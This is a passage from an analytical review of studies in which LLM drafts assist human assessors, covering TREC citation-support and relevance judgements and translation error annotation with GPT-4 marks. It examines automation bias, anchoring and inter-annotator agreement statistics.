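In the published counts, GPT-4o chose its three labels in similar proportions in both sets. Applying the draft condition's agreement rate for each label to the from-scratch condition's mix of labels gives an overall agreement of 71% instead of 72%, so the mix accounts for about one point of the 16-point rise. The passages in those 14 topics may still have been clearer, or the assessors may have been different people with different habits.

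The large number of judgements is also less reassuring than it looks, because assessors worked through one topic at a time. The labels within a topic therefore share a question, often a passage and presumably an assessor. To judge chance variation, it is closer to the truth to compare 22 topics with 14 than 6,742 judgements with 4,165. If one very agreeable assessor had handled three of the 14 topics and approved every label, agreement in the draft condition could have risen by about six points. Even so, it would be odd for easier topics alone to produce a rise of 16 points, all of it involving the vaguest label.

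TREC's main concern is ranking systems, and the human and GPT-4o rankings agreed less when assessors had the draft, even though agreement on labels improved. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order is $(1-\tau)/2$. When Thakur and colleagues ranked systems by how well their citations supported their sentences, tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings was 0.884 when assessors worked from scratch and 0.792 when they had the draft. The share of pairs in opposite order therefore rose from about 6% to about 10%.

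This is probably because averages over 14 topics are noisier than averages over 22. Tau for single answers, which are not averaged over topics, rose from 0.47 to 0.61.

### Who was right?

Higher agreement with GPT-4o is desirable only if GPT-4o was right. To check this, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. They also had Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, judge the same disagreements using GPT-4o's prompt.

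In the from-scratch condition, this independent judge chose GPT-4o's label in 51% of the cases and the assessor's in 31%. (In the remaining 18% the judge chose the third label.) With the draft, the figures were 52% and 37%. The kappas show the same tendency:

| Kappa on the re-judged disagreements | From scratch | With draft |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person and GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Independent person and assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |
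| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 and assessor | −0.20 | −0.06 |

The sample leaves out every item on which the assessors agreed with GPT-4o, which lowers kappa however good they are, so a kappa of −0.03 need not mean that they were guessing. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and each is right in half of these cases. A third person will then agree with each of them 50% of the time, which gives a kappa of about zero (if "yes" and "no" are equally common) despite the annotators' 80% accuracy across all questions.

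The difference between the two rows does carry information. On items where the assessor and GPT-4o chose the same label, any third judge agrees with both or with neither, so those items can't favour either side. One can therefore estimate the overall difference from the disagreements alone. From scratch, 44% of items were disagreements, and the independent judge sided with GPT-4o in 20 percentage points more of them:

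$$0.44 \times (0.51 - 0.31) \approx 0.09$$

By this judge's standard, GPT-4o's labels were right on about 9 more items in every 100 than the assessors' labels. With the draft, the same sum gives $0.279 \times (0.52 - 0.37) \approx 0.04$. (Both figures treat the sampled cases as typical of all disagreements.)

This can be read in favour of the drafts, since they brought the assessors closer to the independent judge. But it also casts some doubt on the value of human review. When assessors in the draft condition saw GPT-4o's label and changed it, the independent judge agreed with the new label in 37% of cases and with the original in 52%. If the assessors had simply approved every draft, their labels would have matched this judge's slightly more often.

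All of this depends on one independent judge, who seems to have been lenient. On the re-judged items, the assessors' most common label was "no support" (47%), both models chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent judge chose "full support" half the time. These are three different standards, and a lenient judge will tend to side with the more lenient of two parties, whether or not that party read the passage better. Llama's strong preference for GPT-4o's labels adds little evidence, because the two models use "partial support" similarly and may well make the same mistakes.

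*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studies LLM judges for code summaries and commit messages. It finds that when human raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge seem to match or surpass people. A similar caution may apply to the TREC re-judging, which used one person's label instead of a pooled one but consists entirely of contested items.

Some of the assessors' errors were plain slips. One sentence described Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", yet the assessor chose "no support". In other cases, assessors chose "full support" for a claim that the passage did not contain. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessors relied on prior knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o's errors included confusing police with security specialists,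 ignoring the ends of sentences, and choosing "partial support" when a passage shared the sentence's theme but supported none of its content.

Other GPT-4o judgements are harder to call errors. One sentence said that Swift's relationship with Taylor Lautner, when she was 20 and he was 17, was controversial because of the age difference. The passage gives their ages and adds that the relationship was possibly illegal in many states. Thakur and colleagues count "full support" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake, but a strict reader could argue that "possibly illegal" is the writer's own comment and doesn't show that anyone objected at the time.

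The definitions also allow such differences. A passage about Swift's love life that backs no part of a sentence doesn't meet the definition of "partial support", but it doesn't quite meet the definition of "no support" either, because it isn't "completely irrelevant". GPT-4o's prompt left out the words about irrelevance, which makes "no support" easier to choose, but GPT-4o still chose it less often than people did.

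So the assessors made mistakes that a draft could have helped them catch, and they also seem to have applied a stricter standard. The re-judging can't separate the effects of the mistakes from those of the stricter standard. To do that, several people would have to judge the same contested items, and the original assessors would have to reconsider their own labels without the draft, much as Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators did.

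### Relevance judgements at the same conference

Largely the same researchers, Upadhyay and colleagues, also tried LLM drafts on an older task, judging how relevant a passage is to a search query. Clarke and Dietz (2024) describe and criticise this study in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. It compared fully manual judgements with those of UMBRELA, a tool that prompts an LLM to rate relevance, and with two mixed procedures. In one, UMBRELA only filtered the passages before people judged them, and in the other, people refined UMBRELA's ratings.

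According to NIST's data page, *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025), the assessors in both mixed procedures did not judge passages that UMBRELA had rated below "related". When they refined a rating, NIST told them whether it was "related", "highly relevant" or "perfectly relevant". They could therefore correct a rating that was too high, but not one that had wrongly placed a good passage below "related".

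UMBRELA alone ranked the systems much as the fully manual judgements did, with a tau of 0.89. The procedures that mixed human and LLM judgement did no better. Clarke and Dietz quote the study's finding that "LLM assistance does not appear to increase correlation with fully manual assessments". The study concluded that involving people added cost without obvious benefit.

One would need the individual labels to tell whether the reviewers simply deferred to the model, because the correlation between rankings can be high either way. Reviewers who approve every rating unread will reproduce the model's ranking exactly, and careful reviewers whose corrections fall evenly on all the systems will leave it much the same.

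Clarke and Dietz also dispute that the ranking was good enough. Weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones, which raises the overall tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so people and UMBRELA ranked about 24% of the pairs of systems in opposite order. Some drop is inevitable among systems with similar scores, and Clarke and Dietz themselves point out that people had judged only 27 queries.

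Their stronger evidence is an entry that a team from the University of Waterloo, where Clarke works, built to exploit automatic evaluation. The team used GPT-4o to choose and order the passages, and the entry came 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human judgement. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA's ratings to reorder its results. Twelve systems got nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, when UMBRELA graded them, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgement.

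Reviewers who mostly keep the model's ratings will pass on much of that inflation, and the published scores will be labelled "checked by humans". Nobody ran the simulation with reviewed ratings, so how much they would pass on is unknown.

### Later tracks and newer models

In the 2025 track, people and a model again both judged support, but independently of each other. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST assessors and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored the citations on 17 topics. The assessors were again stricter. The highest-scoring system got 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from the model, and a mid-table system got 0.41 and 0.68.

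Assessors and GPT-4.1 also checked which key facts each answer contained. Both used the same list of facts, which models had drafted and people had edited. Again, the assessors gave lower scores than GPT-4.1 to all 20 systems that both checked.

In a separate task in 2025, agreement was again high on rankings but low on labels. Models rated relevance on a five-point scale, and even the best entry matched the human label only 34% of the time (kappa 0.21).

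LLM evaluators can also be stricter than people. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for questions about data centres and environmental justice, had people and two models check 185 claims against their sources. GPT-4o flagged 7 claims (4%) as unsupported, and the newer model Astra flagged 25 (14%). The human rate fell between the two, with 35 of 370 labels (9%) marking a claim as unsupported. Reviewers who see drafts from a model like Astra may therefore raise the support rating more often than they lower it, and if the draft influences them, it would make their labels harsher. The TREC finding that reviewers stay stricter than the draft is based on GPT-4o's drafts and should not be expected to hold for every model.

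The *EJAI* raters also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.34, compared with 0.20 between GPT-4o and a person. The TREC support study would be easier to interpret with a comparable figure for two assessors working from scratch on the same items. Its 56% agreement with a model would be close to human agreement if people agree with each other 60% of the time, but far below it if they agree 90% of the time.

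Neither the 2025 RAG track nor its multilingual counterpart repeated the experiment of showing assessors a support label. The multilingual track's organisers used no LLMs in the human annotation of short reports, "to avoid any biases" (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 track that compares LLM judges with manual labelling, accepted manual and semi-automatic entries as well as automatic ones, so it could provide a new comparison. Entries were due in October 2026.

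## Scoring translations with errors already marked by a model

The TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's answer to the same question they had to answer. A model can also supply only the evidence and leave the judgement to the reviewer. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. GPT-4 marked suspected errors in German translations, and professional translators edited the marks and then chose a score themselves. The researchers conclude that automation bias was low, and one of their arguments is that the model never suggested a score.

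### Marking errors before scoring

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems every year, partly by human judgement. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to collect these judgements. An annotator compares a segment of text (a sentence or a paragraph) with its translation and highlights every stretch that is wrong. She labels each error as minor (such as clumsy style) or major (such as a changed meaning), and uses a special tag for text that the translation left out. She then scores the whole segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect).

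For example, one system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb that means entering data into a computer. The annotator marked two places, because the wrong main verb had also led to the wrong auxiliary verb, and gave the translation 70.

An older and more expensive method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), calculates the score from the marks. A common formula is

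$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

This penalises the burrata translation twice for one mistake. It also makes the score twice as bad when a text is twice as long, even if errors are just as frequent. Kocmi and colleagues therefore have annotators mark the errors first, then choose the score themselves while the errors stay visible on the screen. They call this priming, and expect people to score more accurately when they can see the errors.

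In the assisted version, the annotator starts with a translation whose errors are already marked. A tool called GEMBA prompts GPT-4 to list the errors, and the annotator can delete marks, add new ones, or change their position or severity. In one case, GPT-4 flagged "Mr. Kaffee" as an error in a translation of "Will not buy Mr. Coffee again", and the annotator lowered its severity. In another, the English writer hated *classes* on fine arts and literature, but in the German version he hated art and literature themselves. The annotator moved GPT-4's mark to the tag for missing text.

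### More marks, lower scores

The test material came from WMT's 2023 campaign and consisted of 207 English segments, each with 13 German translations, one by a human and 12 by machines. Zouhar and colleagues hired 21 professional translators for the assisted version, ran it twice with different people, and asked about 30% of them to repeat their work two months later. Agreement here means the Spearman correlation between two sets of scores.

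| | Unassisted | Assisted | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Share of marks labelled major | 37% | 46% | 45% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | – |
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s | – |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.376 | 0.533 | – |
| Agreement with oneself | 0.222 | 0.486 | – |

Having GPT-4 mark errors in advance saved annotators six seconds per segment, or about 10%. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize the time per marked error, which fell from 71 to 31 seconds. But GPT-4 had made most of the marks in the assisted version, so this measure makes the annotators look faster than they were.

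The number of errors marked per segment more than tripled with assistance, from 0.45 to 1.63, but the size of the increase depends on the comparison group. The 0.45 comes from eight bilingual annotators. Ten translators from another company marked 1.00 errors per segment when they worked on the same material unassisted, and the MQM experts in WMT's own campaign marked 3.37. The assisted annotators were professional translators, like the group of ten, so the rise from 1.00 to 1.63 may be the fairer comparison.

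The fall in the average score is harder to attribute to the choice of annotators. The second unassisted group marked twice as many errors as the first but gave a higher average score, 84.5, and the assisted average is well below both. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks drew attention to a translation's errors. That seems the most likely explanation, though there are only two unassisted groups to compare.

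It isn't clear how many of the additional marks are real errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, summarise the result as a rise in recall, the share of actual errors that someone marks. But more marks raise recall only if the new ones are right. GEMBA is designed to mark too much, on the theory that people delete a false mark faster than they find a missing one.

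Annotators deleted an estimated 0.3 of GPT-4's 1.51 marks per segment and added about 0.4 new ones, based on the published breakdown of edits. Some of these edits only moved a mark by a few characters, which the interface handles as a deletion and an addition. Even so, 0.4 is close to the 0.45 errors per segment that the first unassisted group found, so the assisted annotators evidently kept looking for errors. About three quarters of the marks in the final data were still GPT-4's.

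### What the model left unmarked

GPT-4 marked no errors in about 24% of the segments, and annotators added none in 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this to confirm that GPT-4 rarely misses errors. However, annotators who trusted the model would also have added none.

The 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because annotators who mark 0.45 errors per segment must leave at least 55% of all segments blank, and the segments that GPT-4 left blank were presumably among the best. To interpret the figure, one would need to know how often unassisted annotators found errors in those same segments.

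*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the recall is high. It compared the errors marked by two automatic systems, one of them GEMBA with GPT-4o, with those marked by several groups of people. The systems covered 81–85% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but only 36–49% of those that the study's own annotators found using error span annotation, and 33–44% of those that highly skilled translators found under a more thorough procedure. A model can therefore seem to catch nearly every error when the people it is compared with also miss many. These figures come from other data and a later model, so they may not hold for the 2023 translations. If they do, reviewers had far more errors left to find than the 88% suggests.

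### Three tests for automation bias

Zouhar and colleagues checked whether annotators came to rely on GPT-4 as the work went on. The annotators kept, deleted and added marks at much the same rates at the end of a session as at the beginning, which rules out reliance that grows over a few hours. But the rates would also have been steady if annotators had relied on the model too much from the first segment, so the researchers also planted errors.

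For every 100 segments, there were 12 in which the researchers had damaged the translation and left the damage unmarked. In their example, a correct translation would say that some people postponed a meeting again yesterday. The damaged version reads "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". GPT-4's mark on the wrong pronoun "He" remained, but "squirrels are never" had no mark. Each annotator also saw the undamaged version at another point, so the researchers could compare the two.

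| Result on planted errors | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version got more marks | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version got a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average score, undamaged | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score, damaged | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues report overall pass rates of 65% without assistance and 69% with it, which match the averages of the first three rows. The overall increase obscures a loss in scoring because it averages that loss with a gain in marking, and WMT uses the scores to rank systems.

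The two results are easier to reconcile if annotators can notice an error without marking it. Without assistance, they lowered the score in 86% of cases but marked the planted error in only 56%, so in at least 30% of cases they gave the damaged version a lower score without marking the error. Some of these lower scores will be chance, but many annotators probably saw that the sentence was nonsense and went straight to the slider. With assistance, this happened in at least 5% of cases. People who spend their time editing marks may be more inclined to mark what they notice, in which case the rise in planted errors marked, from 56% to 71%, exaggerates the gain in attention.

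The fall from 86% to 76% could mean that assisted annotators paid less attention, judging the marked words and skimming the rest. It could also have occurred because they gave the undamaged versions lower scores, which left less room for the damaged ones to score worse. The two conditions also involved different people. The planted errors therefore don't establish whether assistance made annotators careless.

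These checks are also easy, since anyone who reads the sentence will notice the squirrels, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues' warning about artificial errors applies here. Even so, assisted annotators left the squirrels unmarked in nearly three in ten of their checks.

More importantly, the test covers only errors that the model misses. GEMBA's typical fault is marking correct text, and nobody planted false marks to see how many the annotators would leave in. A false mark on an unusual but correct phrase looks plausible, and an annotator needs some confidence to delete it.

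### After a visible miss

Annotators accepted 84% of GPT-4's suggestions in the document just before a planted error, but 73% in the document just after. This drop, a side effect of the planted errors, may be the best evidence on how annotators treated the marks. Zouhar and colleagues call it a slight loss of trust and say it shows that annotators are sensitive to the model's mistakes.

That is fair, but the drop also affects how we should read the 84%. If the planted errors fell at arbitrary points, the suggestions before and after them should have been about equally good on average, and an annotator who judged each one purely on its merits would have accepted the same share of both. The 11-point difference means that roughly one in eight of the suggestions annotators normally accepted depended on how much they trusted the model at that moment. Either they had been approving some marks too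 readily, or they became suspicious and began to delete good ones. Telling which would require an independent judgement of the marks they rejected.

The drop in acceptance didn't last. There were 12 planted errors per 100 segments and an average of about three segments per document, so annotators met a planted error roughly every third document. Most of the documents "before" one planted error therefore came soon after another, yet acceptance in them was back at 84%. If acceptance dropped because annotators were taking extra care, a team that wants to keep reviewers alert would have to show them mistakes quite often.

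### Separate scores, shared marks

For scores calculated from the error marks with the MQM formula, agreement between annotators rises from 0.327 to 0.671, partly because both annotators started with the same marks and kept most of them. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard the scores that people chose themselves as different, since "only the annotators themselves assign the final score".

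Zouhar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement between annotators to "unified priming". Annotators who see the same errors marked think about the same passages, so their scores are closer than if each had started with an unmarked translation, even though they choose the scores themselves. If the marks can align people's scores, it is hard to see how those scores could be free of the model's influence. This influence is much closer to anchoring than to automation bias in the narrow sense of unchecked approval, because the annotators didn't copy a score. The anchor is a set of highlighted words instead of a number.

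Annotators who mark errors themselves are also primed, but each by her own marks. If she overlooks an error or considers it good style, it doesn't affect the score she gives. Giving everyone the same marks removes both the oversights and the differences in taste.

The figures for agreement with oneself suggest that oversights and other noise mattered more. Without assistance, annotators' scores correlated at only 0.222 with their own scores two months later, which is less than their correlation with other people (0.376). If stable personal standards had caused most of the disagreement, people would have agreed with themselves better than with strangers. Only some of the annotators repeated their work, so the exact figures may be shaky, but they give little sign of strong individual tastes for the marks to suppress. (Translation into German may differ in this respect from judging the creativity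 of a story.)

With assistance, annotators' agreement with themselves rose to 0.486. They saw GPT-4's marks again in the second session, which served somewhat as a reminder of the first, so the increase isn't evidence that their opinions had become steadier.

The MQM judgements by WMT's experts are the best available check on whether the scores also became more accurate. The assisted scores matched the experts' better than the unassisted scores did for single segments, and about equally well for whole systems. So the marks probably helped annotators see real errors, but the large rise in agreement did not bring a similar improvement in ranking the systems, which is the purpose of the evaluation.

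### The GPT-4 system came first

Zouhar and colleagues also propose a way to compare annotation methods that doesn't require correct answers. They rank the systems using a small random sample of segments, then calculate the share of system pairs that are in the same order as in the ranking from all the data. With ten segments per system, this share is 84.4% for assisted scores and 81.9% for unassisted scores. They estimate that 2,000 assisted annotations would be as useful as 2,500 unassisted ones.

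The reasoning behind this measure uses a simple model of a score:

$$y_{m,i} = a_m - d_i + \varepsilon_{m,i}$$

Here $y_{m,i}$ is the score of system $m$ on segment $i$, $a_m$ is how good the system really is, $d_i$ is how hard the segment is, and $\varepsilon_{m,i}$ is noise. All systems translate the same segments, so the difficulty cancels out when comparing their averages. With enough segments the noise averages out too, leaving the true ranking. A method with less noise needs fewer segments to find that ranking.

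This works only if the method doesn't favour any system, as Zouhar and colleagues state. Suppose the draft marks give each system an advantage or disadvantage $b_m$:

$$y_{m,i} = a_m + b_m - d_i + \varepsilon_{m,i}$$

The extra term does not average out, so more data leads very consistently to a ranking by $a_m + b_m$. The measure can't detect this because it compares the method only with itself. GPT-4's marks without human involvement score 85.7% on the same test, higher than the assisted annotators.

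Some evidence suggests that such an advantage existed. GPT-4, prompted with five example translations, was one of the systems compared. GEMBA and the assisted annotators both ranked it first, while the WMT experts ranked the human translation first. GPT-4 was marking its own translations, the circularity that worries Dietz, and when it marked no errors, annotators seldom added any. Its first place alone doesn't prove a bias, since it may well have been the best of the machine systems. Zouhar and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model. They suggest using different LLMs to mark the errors, and advise against the method when the annotations will be used to evaluate automatic metrics, because the annotations are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks.

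The bias would matter more under another of their proposals, which is to save up to 24% of the budget by skipping the segments in which GPT-4 finds no errors and counting them as perfect. In their data, this changed the order of only one pair of systems, and the average human score for these segments was 95. But annotators had added errors in 12% of them, and such errors would go uncounted if the segments were skipped. A system that makes the kinds of mistakes GPT-4 overlooks would have more of its segments skipped.

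### Translation campaigns in 2025 and 2026

*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents a free annotation tool that offers the assisted method as one of several options, and reports that WMT's 2026 campaign uses the tool. In a related method, described in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), reviewers edit error marks without knowing who made them.

WMT itself has continued to use errors marked by people. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which annotators for 14 language pairs found and marked the errors themselves. The organisers dropped planted errors as a quality check, citing their cost and low reliability. Instead, they gave every annotator for a language one identical task so they could see who was unusually strict or careless.

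The 2025 results show why one might want a model's help. Correlations between annotators on the shared task ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. A researcher who went through the Serbian data found that annotators had left obviously wrong and even non-existent words unmarked, and had marked correct passages as errors.

Automatic metrics ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one of the language pairs. Human annotators ranked it considerably lower in several of them, for instance between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese. Its developers had used two metrics as a training signal, one of them a version of GEMBA, so the system had learned to produce translations that such metrics score highly. If GEMBA had marked the errors in advance, these translations would probably have reached the annotators with almost no errors marked. Nobody has tested how many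 of the unmarked errors the annotators would have caught.

Newer models don't obviously solve this. In 2026, Almaghout and colleagues compared error marks from four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, with marks made by people. Agreement on overlapping stretches of text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 between two people and 0.44 between a person and the best model. For minor errors, the figures were 0.33 and 0.17. As translation systems improve, minor errors increasingly decide which one is better, so a reviewer would need to add the marks that the model tends to leave out. They still recommend looking into joint work by people and models, since neither is reliable alone.

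Agreement can also rise without any machine judgement. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators several translations of the same document side by side. With three at once instead of one, the average gap between two annotators' scores shrank from 20 to 17 points, and the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. That reduction of about 24 seconds is larger than the six seconds saved with GPT-4's marks, though the studies used different languages and people. In a smaller trial, clearer guidelines and a redesigned scale had already narrowed the gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

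Seeing translations side by side also influences annotators, who score a translation slightly lower when it is next to a much better one. But this influence comes from the translations themselves and does not depend on which errors a particular model marks. WMT (2026) chose the side-by-side method for its human annotations, which also serve as the correct answers in a competition between automatic error detectors. If annotators had started from GEMBA's marks, a detector could have done well in that competition by marking errors the way GEMBA does.

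## Editing translation error marks without knowing who made them

Translators who started from GPT-4's error marks agreed with each other more than translators who started from nothing. Starting from a colleague's marks or their own earlier ones might have had the same effect. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (October 2025), six researchers at Google compared these three starting points. They asked experts to correct existing error marks on translations without telling them where the marks came from. The researchers conclude that editing improves the marks, mostly because people find errors that the first pass missed.

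### Who edited whose marks

The news texts came from WMT's 2023 campaign and comprised 100 English segments, each with 13 German translations, and 247 Chinese segments, each with 16 English translations. The ten raters for German and eight for English were professional translators who regularly do MQM work, in which they also assign each error a category such as grammar or mistranslation.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are the three raters for one document. Each first marks the errors in all its translations from scratch. Two automatic systems, GEMBA with GPT-4 and a version of AutoMQM, also mark the translations. This version of AutoMQM is Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with extra training on expert marks from earlier WMT campaigns. The researchers then randomly assign the raters' marks among the three for editing. Anna might edit her own, for example, while Ben and Carla edit each other's. The researchers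 also randomly pick two of the three raters to edit the automatic marks, one for each system.

The study's notation borrows the vertical bar from conditional probability. If $h_i$ stands for the marks that rater $i$ made from scratch and $a_x$ for those of machine $x$, then

- $h_i \mid h_i$ is rater $i$ editing her own marks,
- $h_i \mid h_j$ is rater $i$ editing rater $j$'s marks,
- $h_i \mid a_x$ is rater $i$ editing a machine's marks.

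Everyone who edited a draft had already marked the same translations alone, a step missing from CoEval. The published results don't make full use of this step, because they include no comparison between Ben's edited version of Carla's marks and his own first marks. That comparison would show directly where he deferred to hers.

### How many marks survived

| Share of the marks in the draft | Own draft | Another person's | Machine's |
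|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English: kept unchanged | 81.3% | 61.9% | 48.0% |
| Chinese to English: changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Chinese to English: deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| Chinese to English: added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 173.8% |
| English to German: kept unchanged | 83.4% | 67.3% | 47.5% |
| English to German: changed | 6.4% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| English to German: deleted | 10.2% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
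| English to German: added | 41.0% | 54.6% | 202.1% |

(New marks also count as a percentage of the marks in the draft, so they can exceed 100%.)

Raters reviewing their own work deleted about one mark in ten and added three or four for every ten already there, so even specialists evidently miss many errors the first time. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* similarly reports that WMT's standard annotation covered only 21% of the errors found by a more thorough procedure.

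The share of another person's marks that raters keep can indicate deference to drafts in general only when compared with an estimate of what they would have marked alone. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) compared independent raters on the same WMT campaign, giving partial credit where two marks only partly overlapped. By this measure, 38–39% of one rater's marks matched another's for German and 40–45% for English. Yet raters who edited a colleague's marks kept 75–79% of them, with or without changes. Even allowing for the partial overlaps, editors probably kept about a quarter of the colleague's marks that they would not have made themselves. Many of these must be real errors that the editors would have overlooked, given how many they overlooked in their own work, but the counts can't show how many were not.

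Raters deleted machine marks only three or four percentage points more often than a colleague's, but they changed machine marks about twice as often, by moving the boundaries or choosing another severity or category. GPT-4 and Gemini seem to have marked the right place about as often as a colleague did, but to have described the error there less well. Nobody had told the raters which marks came from a machine, so they can't have been reacting to the label "AI".

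The additions look alarming at first, with roughly two new marks for every one in the machine's draft. But people working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the machines, so most of the additions only made up the shortfall. One can put all the conditions on the same scale:

| Marks for every 100 a machine made (estimates) | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Person from scratch | 270 | 270 |
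| Person editing a machine's marks | 250 | 280 |
| Person editing her own marks | 320 | 350 |
| Person editing a colleague's marks | 360 | 360 |

These figures are rough because the published percentages are averages over raters, not over marks. Still, raters who started from a machine's sparse draft ended up with about as many marks as on their first pass, and at least a fifth fewer than when they started from their own earlier marks. Seeing so few marks may have made the translation look better than it was, or the raters may not have wanted to mark everything again by hand. Either way, the machine's draft would influence raters mainly by leading them to leave errors unmarked. That kind of influence was also the hardest to rule out in the experiment with GPT-4's marks.

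In that experiment, about three quarters of the final marks came from GPT-4, whereas little more than a quarter came from the machine here. The MQM raters mark far more errors than other annotators do, so the same kind of draft makes up a much smaller share of the final marks.

### False marks on correct text

The Google researchers planted false marks, whereas the earlier experiment planted errors that the draft had missed. The researchers took one document for each language pair and, in every segment of every translation, marked one or two words that none of the three raters had objected to. Each false mark had a random category and the severity "major". To make the false marks less obvious, the researchers mixed them with the real marks of whichever rater had found the most errors.

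| What raters did with false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The researchers had expected raters to keep almost none of the false marks. A few people account for much of the result. The median rater kept 8.8% of the false marks for Chinese and 13.5% for German, but one German rater kept 78.8%. Most raters were clearly judging the marks, because they kept a colleague's real marks several times as often as the false ones. But if a project gives a document to the rater who kept 78.8%, most of the false marks in it will probably remain, and under the usual MQM formula each false major mark takes five points off the translation's score.

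This comes close to over-reliance in the strict sense, because three professionals, probably including the person now editing, had read those words and found nothing wrong with them. But it is not over-reliance on a machine, since the false marks appeared among a human's real ones.

Because the marks were random, many were also easy to dismiss, such as a "major punctuation error" on two ordinary words in the middle of a correct sentence. So 13–25% may be too low an estimate for the false marks reviewers see in practice.

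### Agreement without a shared draft

The researchers had no list of the true errors, so they judged quality by how closely raters agreed. Their measure, character F1, compares the marked text character by character and gives half credit where two raters marked the same character but disagreed on severity. It is 1 when both the marks and the severities are identical. They also checked how often two raters' marks produced the same ranking of a pair of translations, including ties.

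| Agreement between different raters | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text, both from scratch | 0.306 | 0.324 |
| Marked text, both after editing | 0.359 | 0.394 |
| Verdicts on pairs, both from scratch | 0.526 | 0.572 |
| Verdicts on pairs, both after editing | 0.566 | 0.659 |

Here, "after editing" means comparing $h_i \mid h_i$ with $h_j \mid h_k$. In the example, Anna's edited marks contain only her own work, and Ben's contain only his and Carla's. The two sets have no draft in common, so a shared draft can't explain the rise in agreement. The rise is therefore much better evidence of improvement than the higher agreement among translators who all started from GPT-4's marks.

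Some of the rise could still be chance agreement, because editing left more text marked and neither measure corrects for chance. Two raters who each marked a random 10% of the characters would have an F1 of about 0.10, which would rise to 0.13 if they each marked a third more. The actual increases, 0.053 and 0.070, are both larger than this 0.03 rise. Perrella and colleagues also criticise measures of this type for giving long marks more weight than short ones, although MQM counts each as one error. Agreement on a single bad clause can therefore outweigh several disagreements about words. WMT chose a version of their alternative, which weights long and short marks equally, for its 2026 competition between error detectors.

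### A machine's help or a second look?

To test the machine drafts, the researchers used marks that people had made and then edited as the closest thing to the truth. Against $h_j \mid h_k$, marks from raters who edited a machine's draft had a higher character F1 than marks made from scratch (0.375 versus 0.332 for Chinese, and 0.428 versus 0.368 for German). Against $h_i \mid h_i$, the gain was smaller for German (0.401 versus 0.384) and zero for Chinese. The researchers conclude that good machine drafts improve human marks without extra human work. Editing the drafts took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese and 2% less for German.

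The comparison isn't quite fair, because it pits a first look against a later one. Raters who edited a machine's marks had already worked through the same translations once, which probably helped them find errors and save time whatever the machine had marked. The proper comparison is with other later looks. The published figures allow one, using another person's from-scratch marks as the yardstick:

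| Rise in character F1 over working from scratch | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| After editing one's own marks | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| After editing a colleague's marks | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| After editing a machine's marks | 0.037 and 0.015 | 0.058 and 0.030 |

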